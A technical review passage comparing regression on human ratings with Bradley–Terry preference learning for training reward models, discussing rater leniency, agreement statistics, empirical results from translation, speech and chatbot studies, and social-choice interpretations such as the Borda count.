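The gain from standardising gives a rough estimate of how much raters differ in leniency. When everyone rates the same items, α is approximately the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If we set Var(s) to 1, the total is about 4.3 before standardising and 3.5 after it. If leniency explains the whole difference, Var(b) was about 0.3 Var(e). That is well below 0.57 Var(e), the point calculated earlier above which signs are preferable to raw ratings.

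A later paper by two of the researchers gives a more one-sided account. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) write that the belief that comparisons are easier "turned out to be false" for translation, and report agreement of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. They calculated these figures after dropping the least self-consistent raters, using a different cutoff for each format, which left only eight raters in one group and five in the other. When they instead removed the translations that were hardest to agree on, agreement was slightly higher for comparisons (0.35) than for ratings (0.32).

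### From agreement to a trained scorer

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a scorer on each kind of judgment, using squared error for the ratings and the Bradley–Terry model for the comparisons. Because 800 translations are very few for a neural network, they also trained both scorers on 90,000 other translations with automatically computed quality scores. They tested how well each scorer's output tracked the number of edits needed to turn a new translation into a human one. In absolute value, the rank correlation was 0.22 for regression and 0.13 for Bradley–Terry.

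The difference probably has little to do with human inconsistency. The researchers repeated the experiment with artificial judgments computed from an automatic quality measure, which contain no leniency or careless mistakes, and regression still did better, 0.26 to 0.13. Losing information about the size of quality differences doesn't explain the result either, because the artificial comparisons were probabilities that depended on that size.

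A more likely explanation is that the test ranked translations of many different sentences on one scale. People compared only pairs of translations of the same sentence, so their comparisons couldn't show whether one sentence's translations were better than another's. The Bradley–Terry scorer also had only 400 pairs to learn from, compared with 800 rated translations.

Next, the researchers used both scorers as reward models to train a translation system. They measured its quality with BLEU, which compares a translation's wording with that of a human translation.

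| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No further training | 27.0 |
| Directly on the 800 human ratings | 27.5 |
| With the Bradley–Terry reward model | 27.8 |
| With the regression reward model | 28.1 |

Both reward models helped, and their benefits differed much less than their rank correlations might suggest. Removing inconsistent raters didn't help much, even though the remaining raters agreed with each other much more. The regression scorer's correlation rose only from 0.22 to 0.23, and the Bradley–Terry scorer's fell slightly. The translation system trained with the filtered ratings still scored 28.1.

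The study is good evidence that a small panel's ratings can train a useful reward model, and that comparisons aren't always the better choice. It is weaker evidence about leniency, because Kreutzer and colleagues standardised each rater's ratings and then averaged them across raters before training. The raters also had translations in common, whereas leniency does the most harm when different raters see different kinds of item. The result therefore supports regression with a correction for the rater, but is little evidence about regression without one.

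### The same people judging both ways

In the studies described so far, one group of people rated and another compared, so differences between the groups could affect the results. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked the same 33 graduate students to do both. The study used 720 conversations from a dataset published by Anthropic, each with two possible chatbot answers. The students rated the answers separately on a five-point scale and, at a different time, said which was better and by how much. Two students judged each item.

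Agreement was similar in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured it with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for comparisons that included the strength of each preference. After the researchers reduced both formats to which answer was preferred, if either, kappa was 0.38 for the ratings and 0.40 for the comparisons.

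The two formats still produced different patterns of disagreement. Two students reached the same verdict in 59% of direct comparisons and 54% of derived ones, but they also chose opposite answers more often in direct comparisons (19% against 14%). Comparing directly seems to have made the students more likely to take sides. A student's direct and derived preferences matched only 60% of the time, and the items that caused the most disagreement were mostly different in each format. A developer can't assume that the two formats measure exactly the same thing.

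*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of seeing two items together from the effect of choosing between them. Professional translators judged the same translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two. The researchers reduced all the results to wins, losses and ties, then calculated Krippendorff's α.

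| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, marking errors | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Side by side, choosing only | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Side by side, marking errors | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Asking translators only to choose the better translation barely improved agreement, although Song and colleagues estimate that it cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. Marking errors with the translations side by side improved agreement the most, and it also gives each translation its own score. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both 67% of the time if they saw them together, compared with 27% if they saw them separately. Much of the benefit that people attribute to comparisons may therefore come from seeing the items side by side, which developers can also let people do when collecting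 ratings.

### Why agreement figures are hard to compare

The same judgments can give different agreement figures depending on how researchers express them. Suppose two raters have no leniency, and their numerical ratings have a correlation of ρ. If we turn their ratings of random pairs into comparisons, and the ratings are normally distributed, the raters choose the same item with probability

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

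Chance agreement is one half, so kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance, is

κ = (2/π) arcsin(ρ)

If ρ is 0.50, the raters choose the same item two thirds of the time, which gives a κ of 0.33. Agreement appears to fall from 0.50 to 0.33, although the raters' opinions are the same. Dsouza and Kovatchev's ratings show a similar drop, from 0.48 as scores to 0.38 as preferences.

This makes the figures from Kreutzer and colleagues harder to interpret. By the same formula, an agreement of 0.24 on comparisons corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between the underlying differences, which is higher than the 0.28 for standardised ratings. But the researchers had deliberately paired translations of different quality, so the higher figure doesn't prove that comparing was more reliable. The ratings also varied between sentences, not just between the two translations of each sentence.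 The similar raw figures of 0.23 and 0.24 therefore don't show which format had less noise.

Agreement also depends on how much the items differ in quality. If quality and noise have equal variance, ratings from two equally lenient raters have a correlation of 0.50. If a developer keeps only answers of similar quality, reducing the variance of quality to a quarter of what it was, the correlation falls to 0.20, even though the raters are just as careful. Song and colleagues chose translation systems of similar quality, which helps explain why even professionals agreed so little.

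The choice of statistic can also affect how consistent people appear. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people compared each of 400 pairs of responses in dementia-care conversations. Their agreement was 0.52 by Fleiss' kappa and 0.59 by Krippendorff's α. One likely reason is that Fleiss' kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious, whereas α can treat a win and a tie as a smaller disagreement than a win and a loss.

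Clear instructions can have a larger effect than the choice of statistic. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 for comparisons under a fixed protocol with four criteria. All three raters gave the same label to 70 of the 100 items. Agreement on comparisons in these studies ranges from 0.24 to 0.71, a much wider spread than the typical difference between rating and comparing within one study.

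### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Raters can agree because they share a bias. Suppose everyone gives extra credit to long answers. A rating then contains quality, a shared bias c(x) and individual noise:

y = s(x) + c(x) + e

If all three parts are independent and have a variance of 1, the correlation between two raters' scores is 2/3, compared with 1/2 without the bias. But the correlation between a rating and the true quality falls from 0.71 to 0.58. The bias makes the raters look more reliable while making their ratings less accurate. Averaging more raters doesn't remove it, and neither does canceling each rater's leniency.

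Side-by-side comparison could strengthen such a bias by making differences in length easier to see. Song and colleagues suspected that length influenced their translators, and found that agreement in both side-by-side formats was highest for the shortest passages. This fits their suspicion, but short passages are also easier to judge.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models acting as raters agreed with one another more than student raters did, and warned that this may reflect bias and a lack of diversity. The models' judgments of which answer was better correlated moderately with the students' judgments, but the models and students agreed poorly on how much better it was.

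### School essays and outside evidence

Educational researchers can sometimes check judgments of a pupil's work against the pupil's results on other assessments. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) does this with English essays from the GCSE, a school-leaving exam usually taken at 16. Examiners had both compared the essays and marked them several times. The paper tests how well the scores from each method predicted the pupils' results on separate assessments.

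Marks predicted those results better when several examiners marked each essay, and statistical scaling of the marks helped too. Benton and Gallacher concluded that the number of judgments and the statistical modelling could explain any advantage of comparisons. They pointed out that comparisons always pass through a statistical model before they become scores, whereas a pupil usually receives an examiner's mark unchanged. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, a response to their article, quotes their claim that "fancy statistics" explain much of the apparent advantage.

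The number of judgments also explains why researchers in education often report much higher reliability for comparisons than the agreement figures above would suggest. Those researchers usually measure the reliability of a final score based on many judgments, not the agreement between two people. If a single judgment has reliability r, the average of k independent judgments has reliability

k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

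Agreement on raw translation ratings is r = 0.23, and at that level averaging ten raters gives a reliability of 0.75. An essay that examiners compare ten times should therefore have a more reliable score than one that a single examiner marks, even if each comparison is no more accurate than a mark.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 sets of comparisons and found that ten comparisons per item were generally enough. Scale separation reliability, the usual measure, estimates how much of the variation in the final scores is real rather than estimation error. Kinnear and colleagues found it a reasonable substitute for reliability between groups of raters, but recommend requiring at least 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.

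## Which method has trained the better scorer in direct tests

An ideal test of leniency would fit several scorers to the same human ratings. The first would use regression on the raw ratings, which can absorb the raters' leniency into the scorer. The second would add an offset for each rater to prevent this. If the second scorer were better, leniency would be the likely reason. A third would be trained with the logistic loss on pairs of ratings from the same rater. Pairs remove leniency as well as offsets do, so any further change would come from the loss or from ignoring the size of the gap between the ratings in each pair.

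Nobody seems to have published a direct test of preference learning against regression on inconsistent ratings of chatbot answers. Mittag and colleagues distorted the scores of whole batches, but they compared only versions of regression. Kreutzer and colleagues found that regression beat the Bradley–Terry model in a translation study, but they had already standardised the ratings. Most other comparisons change several things at once, such as the raters, the question they answer and the loss function.

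### Exact scores

Christiano and colleagues published an early comparison in 2017 that involved no human raters. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, where a program can calculate the true reward. In one version, the program picked the better of two short clips, and the scorer learned from these choices. In another, the program gave each clip's true total reward, and the scorer fitted the totals by squared error. They then measured how well the agents performed after training with each scorer.

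On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than regression, although the exact totals used for regression contained more information. Christiano and colleagues think that regression struggled because the rewards varied so much in size. Squared error gives most weight to the largest values. A 10% error on a clip worth 100 points adds 100 to the loss, while a 10% error on a clip worth 1 point adds 0.01, so a scorer can get clips with small totals badly wrong while barely increasing the loss. For the Atari games, the team had clipped the rewards so that little more than their sign remained, and neither method was consistently better.

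A program that reports true rewards scored the robot tasks, so differences in rater leniency can't explain why comparisons won there. Comparisons won because the rewards varied widely in size. That matters less for human ratings, because no rating on a five-point scale can be a hundred times as large as another.

### An offset for each prompt

Later results have been mixed too. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, cite studies in which pairwise training improved mathematical reasoning and the ordering of speech recordings, and another in which the better method depended on the type of scorer. To find out why, they compared regression on ratings with regression on the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt. Both methods use squared error and preserve how far apart the ratings are, so the test isolates the effect of pairing.

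They assume that the rating of answer a to prompt x is

r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x) + e

where f is what the scorer should learn, e is noise and b is an offset that all answers to the prompt share. The offset need not come from a rater, since some prompts are simply easier to answer well. But if one rater judges all the answers to a prompt, that rater's leniency enters the ratings in exactly this way. If different raters judge different answers to the same prompt, their leniencies don't form a shared offset, and pairing by prompt doesn't remove them.

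A shared offset can't directly change which answer to a prompt has the highest rating. It does harm when the scorer isn't flexible enough to reproduce it and fitting it distorts f. Suppose quality rises by one point for every hundred words. A neutral rater judges answers of 100 and 200 words to one prompt and gives them a 2 and a 3. A rater who is three points too severe judges answers of 300 and 400 words to another prompt. Their qualities are 4 and 5, but they get a 1 and a 2. The best straight line through the four ratings falls by 0.2 points per hundred words, so the scorer rates the shorter answer to every prompt higher. Within each prompt, however, the ratings rise by the correct one point per hundred words.

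Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When the developer chooses from a finite set of scorers, the error bound for raw regression includes the part of the ratings that no scorer in the set can fit, which doesn't shrink with more data. The bound for differences doesn't include this part. They also construct a case in which raw regression almost certainly chooses some wrong answers, while the chance that the pairwise method chooses any falls exponentially with the number of prompts.

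For linear scorers, which add up weighted features of an answer, neither method always wins. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds on squared error are

ratings: misfit + σ²d/N + R²α₀²d/N²

differences: σ²d_C/N + R²α_C²d_C/N²

N is the number of rated answers, σ² is the variance of the noise and R is the largest possible rating. The scorer uses d features, which vary in d_C independent ways between answers to the same prompt. The misfit comes from the offset. Without an offset, the misfit disappears, and a sharper analysis makes the noise term for ratings no larger than the one for differences.

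The two α terms measure how much the estimate depends on a few unusual answers, and α_C can be much larger than α₀ when answers to the same prompt are nearly all alike. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a feature has one value in most answers and another value in the rest. If the rest make up 1% of answers, α₀ is about 2 and α_C about 7. These terms shrink with the square of N, so they matter mainly in small datasets.

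Lee and colleagues then simulated 200 prompts with eight answers each and varied the size of the offset. Only one feature affected quality, and most answers to a prompt had the same value for that feature. In one setting, 2% of answers had the less common value, so only about 30 of the 200 prompts would contain answers of unequal quality. With no offset, raw regression made better choices than the pairwise method in every repetition, because it could also learn from differences between prompts. As the offset grew, the pairwise method overtook it.

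Pairing also discards information, because a prompt with n rated answers provides only n − 1 independent differences. The loss is an eighth with eight answers and half with two. In a larger experiment, Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 real prompts and had three existing reward models rate them. They fitted linear scorers to a language model's internal representations of the answers and measured regret, the reward lost by choosing the answer the scorer rated highest instead of the best one. With 512 rated answers per prompt, pairing reduced regret by 10% to 24%. The lost information may help explain why the advantage was statistically significant for all three reward models only with 64 or more answers per prompt.

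People rarely judge that many answers to one prompt. The ratings in the large experiment also came from a model, so human leniency did not affect them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about pairing answers that a model has rated than about correcting inconsistent human ratings.

### Pairs from the same listener

The most direct evidence about leniency in human ratings comes from research on speech quality. In *Preference-based training framework for automatic speech quality assessment using deep neural network*, Hu, Yasuda and Toda (2023) used 39,784 ratings that 288 listeners gave to recordings from 175 speech systems. Before training a scorer, they turned the ratings into comparisons and tested how well these recovered the ranking of the systems. Some simulations compared only ratings from the same listener, while others also allowed comparisons between different listeners'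 ratings.

Comparing only ratings from the same listener raised the rank correlation with the true order by up to 0.03 when there were few pairs, and slightly when there were many. The ratings and the way of combining them stayed the same, so the gain must come from listeners' constant habits, most obviously leniency. But the simulation is a mild test. Each system had 96 to 288 ratings, so differences in leniency probably mostly averaged out as noise. With about 30,000 pairs, the rank correlation was close to 1. The gain could be much larger if lenient listeners had mostly heard certain systems.

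Hu and colleagues then trained the neural network UTMOS on ratings, and a modified version on pairs rated by the same listener. They tested how well each ranked 187 systems, averaging the results over 20 training runs.

| Training | Method of ranking the systems | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Average predicted score | 0.932 |
| Pairs | Average predicted score | 0.930 |
| Pairs | Wins minus losses over 34,782 test pairs | 0.934 |
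| Pairs | Wins minus losses over 69,564 test pairs | 0.941 |

The improvement to 0.941 is statistically significant, but it appears only when Hu and colleagues compare the recordings' predicted scores and count wins and losses. When they average the scores, the network trained on pairs is no better than the one trained on ratings. They don't report results for counting wins and losses with the original UTMOS scores, so the gain may come more from the counting than from the training.

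UTMOS, the baseline, and its modified version both receive the listener's identity as an input, so both can learn that some listeners score higher than others. Since both methods can handle this leniency, the equivalence between offsets and pairs would suggest similar results.

The loss was also different from the one in the Bradley–Terry model. If g is the gap between two predicted scores and t is 1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss, Hu and colleagues minimise

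loss = (2σ(g) − 1 − t)²

This is squared error on a gap squashed into the range from −1 to 1. Its slope is small for pairs that the scorer gets badly wrong. If the scorer puts the listener's preferred recording 5 points behind, the slope is 0.05 in magnitude, compared with 0.99 for the logistic loss. That limits the damage from careless ratings but makes the scorer's confident mistakes hard to correct.

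### Human judgments of the same answers

Wang and colleagues designed *HelpSteer2-Preference* to compare regression and the Bradley–Terry model on the same prompts and answers. Three to five people judged most pairs, and each chose one of six preference options, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. Raters couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

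To filter these preferences, the team kept the three judgments closest to one another for each pair and rounded their average. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three judgments were still more than two steps apart, and the 22% whose rounded average was zero. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, and 6,766 pairs remained for training.

Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the Bradley–Terry loss. Let g be the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score, and let m be the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better".

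plain: −log σ(g)

margin: −log σ(g − m)

scaled: −m log σ(g)

The margin works like the one Bao and colleagues used, while the scaled loss gives a strong preference three times the weight of an ordinary one. If raters find one answer much better than another and the scorer scores it only 1 point higher, the plain loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94.

The team fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with each loss and tested each version on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the scorer must score the better of two answers higher. They also started a Bradley–Terry training run from the finished regression model.

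| Loss | Accuracy | Accuracy when started from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

On RewardBench, regression beat the plain Bradley–Terry model by 1.5 points and the scaled version by 0.3. The smaller difference means little, because a score near 93 has a standard error of about half a point and Wang and colleagues picked each model's best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmark. They conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters less than using all the information in them, including the strength of preferences.

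Filtering had about as much effect as the choice of loss. Putting back the pairs with wide disagreement lowered the best model's accuracy from 93.7 to 92.7. Using all the judgments instead of the three most similar ones lowered it to 92.3.

The ratings in this test contained little bias from rater leniency for either method to remove. The same people scored both answers to a prompt at the same time, so a lenient group would raise both scores. Averaging three raters also reduces the variance of leniency to a third. The remaining leniency mostly shifts both scores by the same amount, which does no direct harm on RewardBench because it compares only answers to the same prompt. The near tie is therefore evidence of how the methods perform on carefully collected data, but it doesn't show how well regression would work if a different rater had scored each answer.

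A more recent test favored regression more clearly but was less controlled. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, describe two reward models for judging the appearance of generated images. They trained one on five-point ratings with squared error and the other on side-by-side comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, then used each to train an image generator. They report that regression led to better textures and fewer flaws, but they support this with example images, not measurements. They adopted regression for all their reward models of this type.

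Xu and colleagues argue that ratings help because they show how good an image is, not just which image is better. But their training method subtracts the average reward of all images made from the same prompt, so the absolute level can't have helped directly. A simpler explanation is that the two groups of raters judged different qualities. Those giving ratings assessed visual quality and realism, while those comparing images had to consider faithfulness to the prompt first, then distortion, texture and beauty. The two groups also judged separately collected sets of images, and the report includes no measure of how lenient the raters were.

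### Comparisons derived from ratings

Wang and colleagues also tested whether comparisons derived from ratings can replace direct ones. They repeated their best training method with pairs derived from the difference in helpfulness scores. Accuracy on RewardBench was 92.9, compared with 93.7 for direct comparisons. However, both runs started from the regression model, which had already learned from those helpfulness scores and reached 93.0. The derived pairs therefore added almost no new information, which would explain why they didn't help.

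A second experiment avoids this problem. The team trained a chatbot directly on each set of pairs, without a reward model, and tested each chatbot on three benchmarks that use GPT-4 models as raters.

| Benchmark | Before training | Derived comparisons | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 38.1 | 32.6 | 40.4 |
| Arena Hard | 55.7 | 47.7 | 52.8 |
| MT Bench | 8.22 | 8.61 | 8.66 |

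Direct comparisons did better on all three benchmarks, though only slightly on MT Bench. On AlpacaEval, training with derived comparisons made the chatbot worse than before. Part of the difference may be due to the direct comparisons being cleaner data, since agreement after filtering was 0.88 for the preferences and 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings. The derived comparisons also came from averages across raters, so the experiment doesn't test comparisons derived from each rater's own scores.

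*PrefSQA* (Fan and Williamson, 2026) reports a similar pattern for speech. Its scorer, which learns only from preferences, improved slightly on earlier methods when the preferences came from ratings, and more clearly with other data, including simulated pairs with little noise. Fan and Williamson attribute the difference to data quality. Their results suggest that turning noisy ratings into pairs leaves much of the noise in place, as one would expect if leniency is only part of the problem.

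### Training on both

Wang and colleagues got their best results by training with regression first and then on comparisons. The reverse order scored 92.2, which was worse than regression alone. Their Bradley–Terry model produced scores from about −35 to 5, while the ratings ran from 0 to 4, so the regression started with very large errors.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network on preferences and ratings at the same time. It has one output for preferences and several for ratings of qualities such as correctness. The outputs share the rest of the network, and training minimises the sum of the logistic loss and the squared error. They used RewardBench to compare each type of output with a model trained for that purpose alone.

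| Model and preference data | Bradley–Terry alone | Bradley–Terry, joint training | Regression alone | Regression, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 pairs | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Joint training helped every time, but the joint models also saw more data, because each separate model learned from only one of the two datasets. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by deriving the comparisons from the same ratings they used for regression. Joint training then improved the regression scores from 51.3 to 56.8 on one dataset and from 50.0 to 56.3 on another. Guessing would score about 50, so the separately trained regression models had learned almost nothing. GPT-4 also produced the second dataset's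 ratings, so there were no differences in leniency between human raters.

The jointly trained models performed better when Zhang and colleagues used them as reward models. With an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, a chatbot's reward kept rising, but its score from a larger reward model, used as a proxy for human opinion, eventually fell. With joint training, both scores kept rising.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical link between the two losses. They claim that a small mean squared error (MSE) against the true scores guarantees accurate preference probabilities:

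average error in probability ≤ ¼ √(2 × MSE)

The factor of ¼ is correct, because the logistic curve is never steeper than that. But the √2 is too small when the errors on two answers tend to go in opposite directions. Suppose two answers are equally good, and the scorer rates the first a point too high and the second a point too low. The MSE is 1, so the claimed limit is 0.354. But the scorer gives the first answer a probability of σ(2) = 0.881 instead of 0.5, an error of 0.381. Replacing √2 with 2 gives a valid limit of ½ √MSE, which is 0.5 in this example.

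Even the corrected bound does little to guard against leniency, because it concerns errors relative to the true scores, and a developer can measure errors only against ratings. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, a scorer that matched every average rating exactly still ranked the answers backwards.

According to a second theorem, joint training reduces the error of both kinds of output because more judgments provide more information about the shared part of the network, making its estimates less variable. But the argument assumes that those estimates are unbiased. If raters are more lenient toward some kinds of items, their ratings are biased, and joint training can pass that bias to the preference output through the shared part of the network.

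Speech researchers combine the losses too. *URGENT-PK* (2025) gives equal weight to a comparison loss and squared error, using ratings averaged over eight listeners. *Universal Preference-Score-based Pairwise Speech Quality Assessment* (2025) applies both losses to a single predicted score and derives the preferences from the mean opinion scores. Rater leniency affects preferences derived from averages just as it affects the averages. For answers A, B and C, the derived preferences would put A above B and B above C, so both losses would favor the wrong order.

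Within-rater pairs would move the scores toward the right order, but might not move them far enough. In this example, if a developer fits one score per answer and weights the average squared error and the average logistic loss equally, the two effects cancel exactly and all three answers get 3.5. Doubling the weight on the logistic loss restores the right order, but with gaps of about a third of a point instead of one point.

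## When raters differ in more than leniency

Comparing two ratings from the same rater removes only what that rater adds equally to both. A rater may also stretch or compress the scale, judge carelessly, or look for different qualities in an answer than other raters do.

### Raters who stretch or compress the scale

Suppose one rater doubles every answer's distance from the midpoint of a five-point scale, and another halves it. The first rates an answer of quality 4 as a 5, and the second rates an answer of quality 4.5 as a 3.75. Regression on these ratings puts the worse answer first. It also scores bad answers too low when they come from the first rater, who turns a 2 into a 1. This rater's errors average to zero over a balanced set of answers, so subtracting a constant offset from the rater's scores doesn't remove them. If raters receive answers at random, the average stretch is the same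 for every answer and regression gets the order right.

Stretching a rater's scale never changes which of two answers the rater prefers, so comparisons avoid this problem, but compression can still make them noisier. Suppose two answers differ in quality by one point, and each rating picks up noise with a standard deviation of one point as the rater writes it down. The rater who doubles the gaps puts the answers in the right order 92% of the time, and the rater who halves them does so only 64% of the time.

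A rater model can include a slope for each rater as well as an offset:

loss = (a_r f(x) + b_r − y)²

The developer has to fix the average slope, usually at 1, because doubling every slope and halving every score would fit equally well. Estimating slopes also takes more data than estimating offsets. If a rater saw only answers of similar quality, their ratings contain almost no information about their slope. With a good range of answers, the model can distinguish a cautious rater from a careless one, because both have shallow slopes but the careless rater's scores scatter widely around the line.

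### Raters who are noisier than others

Regression still finds the right scores when some raters are noisier than others, because the noise averages to zero, but it wastes data by weighting all ratings equally. Suppose a careful rater's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a careless rater's has 1.5. If both rate an answer, the plain average has an error variance of 0.63, worse than the 0.25 from using the careful rater alone. Weighting each rating by the inverse of its variance gives the careful rater 90% of the weight and reduces the error variance to 0.23.

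Unequal noise can do more harm to comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a gap from how reliably raters notice it. Write the chance that rater r prefers A as

σ(β_r (s(A) − s(B)))

where β_r is high for a careful rater. Suppose A is 1 point better than C, and B is 2 points better than C. Careful raters with β = 2 compare A with C, and careless raters with β = 0.5 compare B with C. The log-odds are 2 for A and 1 for B, so the fitted scores put A above B, and more data from the same raters won't correct the order. Regression would rank the three answers correctly. Uneven assignment of careless raters therefore misleads comparisons in much the same way as uneven assignment of lenient raters misleads regression.

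Estimating β_r for each rater solves this if the raters are linked. But a rater with unusual tastes also disagrees with the others, so a model that allows only for noise will classify that rater as careless and give their ratings little weight.

### Raters who want different things

Suppose 60% of raters give answer A a 6 and answer B a 5 on a ten-point scale, while the other 40% give A a 1 and B a 9. The average rating is 4.0 for A and 6.6 for B, so regression scores B 2.6 points higher. In pairwise comparisons, 60% of raters prefer A, so a Bradley–Terry model scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

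Whether a rater model favors A or B depends on how it adjusts for differences between raters. If everyone rates both answers, adjusting for each rater's offset leaves B ahead by 2.6 points. Standardising each rater's scores gives +1 to the answer they prefer and −1 to the other, and A wins again. The disagreement is therefore about whether to count the size of the gap between a rater's two scores. A developer who adds a scale correction to a rater model has chosen not to count it, perhaps without noticing.

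Which answer is better on average depends on why the minority's scores for A and B are eight times as far apart as the majority's. If A is useless to the minority, B is better on average. But the minority may use extreme scores for everything, so that their 1 and 9 express a mild preference. If they stretch the scale more than 5.3 times as much as the majority, A is better on average.

A rater's scores on other answers can help show whether an extreme rating reflects a strong feeling about the subject or a habit of using extremes, because a habit should appear in all of the rater's scores and not just those on one subject. But someone who feels strongly about everything gives the same ratings as someone who exaggerates everything. To tell them apart, the developer needs outside evidence or an assumption about how to compare people.

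Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this problem either. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this with two imaginary populations in which everyone values item A at 0. In the first, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B is worse on average. In both populations, half the people prefer A and half prefer B, so an algorithm that receives only their comparisons must give the same ranking for both and is wrong about one of them.

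### Preference learning as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a judgment but isn't an input to the scorer, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. They prove that, with hidden context, preference learning with the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by their Borda count, a voting rule.

Let p(a, c) be the share of judgments in which item a beats item c, and count an item against itself as one half. With n items, the Borda count is the average of these shares:

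Borda(a) = (1/n) × sum over all items c of p(a, c)

The proof takes three steps. First, the logistic loss is lowest where its slope with respect to each score is zero. If raters compare every pair equally often, this means that for every item a

sum over all c of σ(f(a) − f(c)) = sum over all c of p(a, c)

The fitted scores therefore reproduce each item's total share of wins, though not necessarily its share against each opponent. Second, suppose that f(a) is greater than f(b). Because σ is strictly increasing, a is more likely than b to beat any opponent c under the model, so the left side is larger for a than for b. Third, the right side is n times the Borda count, so a must also have the higher Borda count. By the same reasoning, items with equal scores have equal counts, so the two rankings are identical. A penalty on large scores adds a term to the left side that also increases with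 f(a), so the argument still holds.

The result requires unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a scorer that can give each item any score. The mix of raters must also be the same for every pair. A real reward model meets these conditions only roughly.

In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colors red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Across everyone's pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red comes first because nobody ranks it last, even though most people like blue best. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) says that Borda-style scoring generally tends to favor compromise answers and mark down polarizing ones.

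The three people who prefer blue could change the result by lying. If they ranked green above red, red would have only 4 wins and blue would come first with 6. Raters can manipulate regression too, by exaggerating their scores.

Preference learning can contradict both the average rating and the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example in which 60% of people value item a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value item b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values item c at 2. Item a has the highest average, at 6 compared with 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But preference learning ranks b first because 90% of people prefer b to c. The Borda counts are 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c, and the Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.03, 1.17 and 0.

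The Borda count also equals an item's average percentile across raters, with each percentile taken from one rater's ranking of all the items. Regression averages the raters' values instead. Converting values to percentiles removes differences in how raters use the scale, but it also removes differences in how strongly they feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, while a minority badly needs the information. Preference learning scores the information low, while regression scores it high. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

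Both methods give the same ranking when the differences between raters behave like noise that is independent from item to item and equally large for each. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds how bad the result can be when they don't. It assumes that people's values lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. If people pick the worst possible item over the best possible one 1% of the time, the Borda winner's average value is at least 18% of the highest achievable. With one comparison per person and many items, no method can guarantee more than about 43%.

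### Learning a spread as well as a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the scorer gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation τ for each answer, and its loss when A beats B is

−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(τ_A² + τ_B²))

The spread is meant to represent disagreement rather than a shortage of data, so it should remain no matter how many judgments the developer collects. A scorer can detect it from patterns like the one in the three-item example, where item a beats both b and c 60% of the time even though b nearly always beats c. Single scores can't produce this pattern, but a large spread for item a can produce it, because the spread makes a's results depend less on its opponent.

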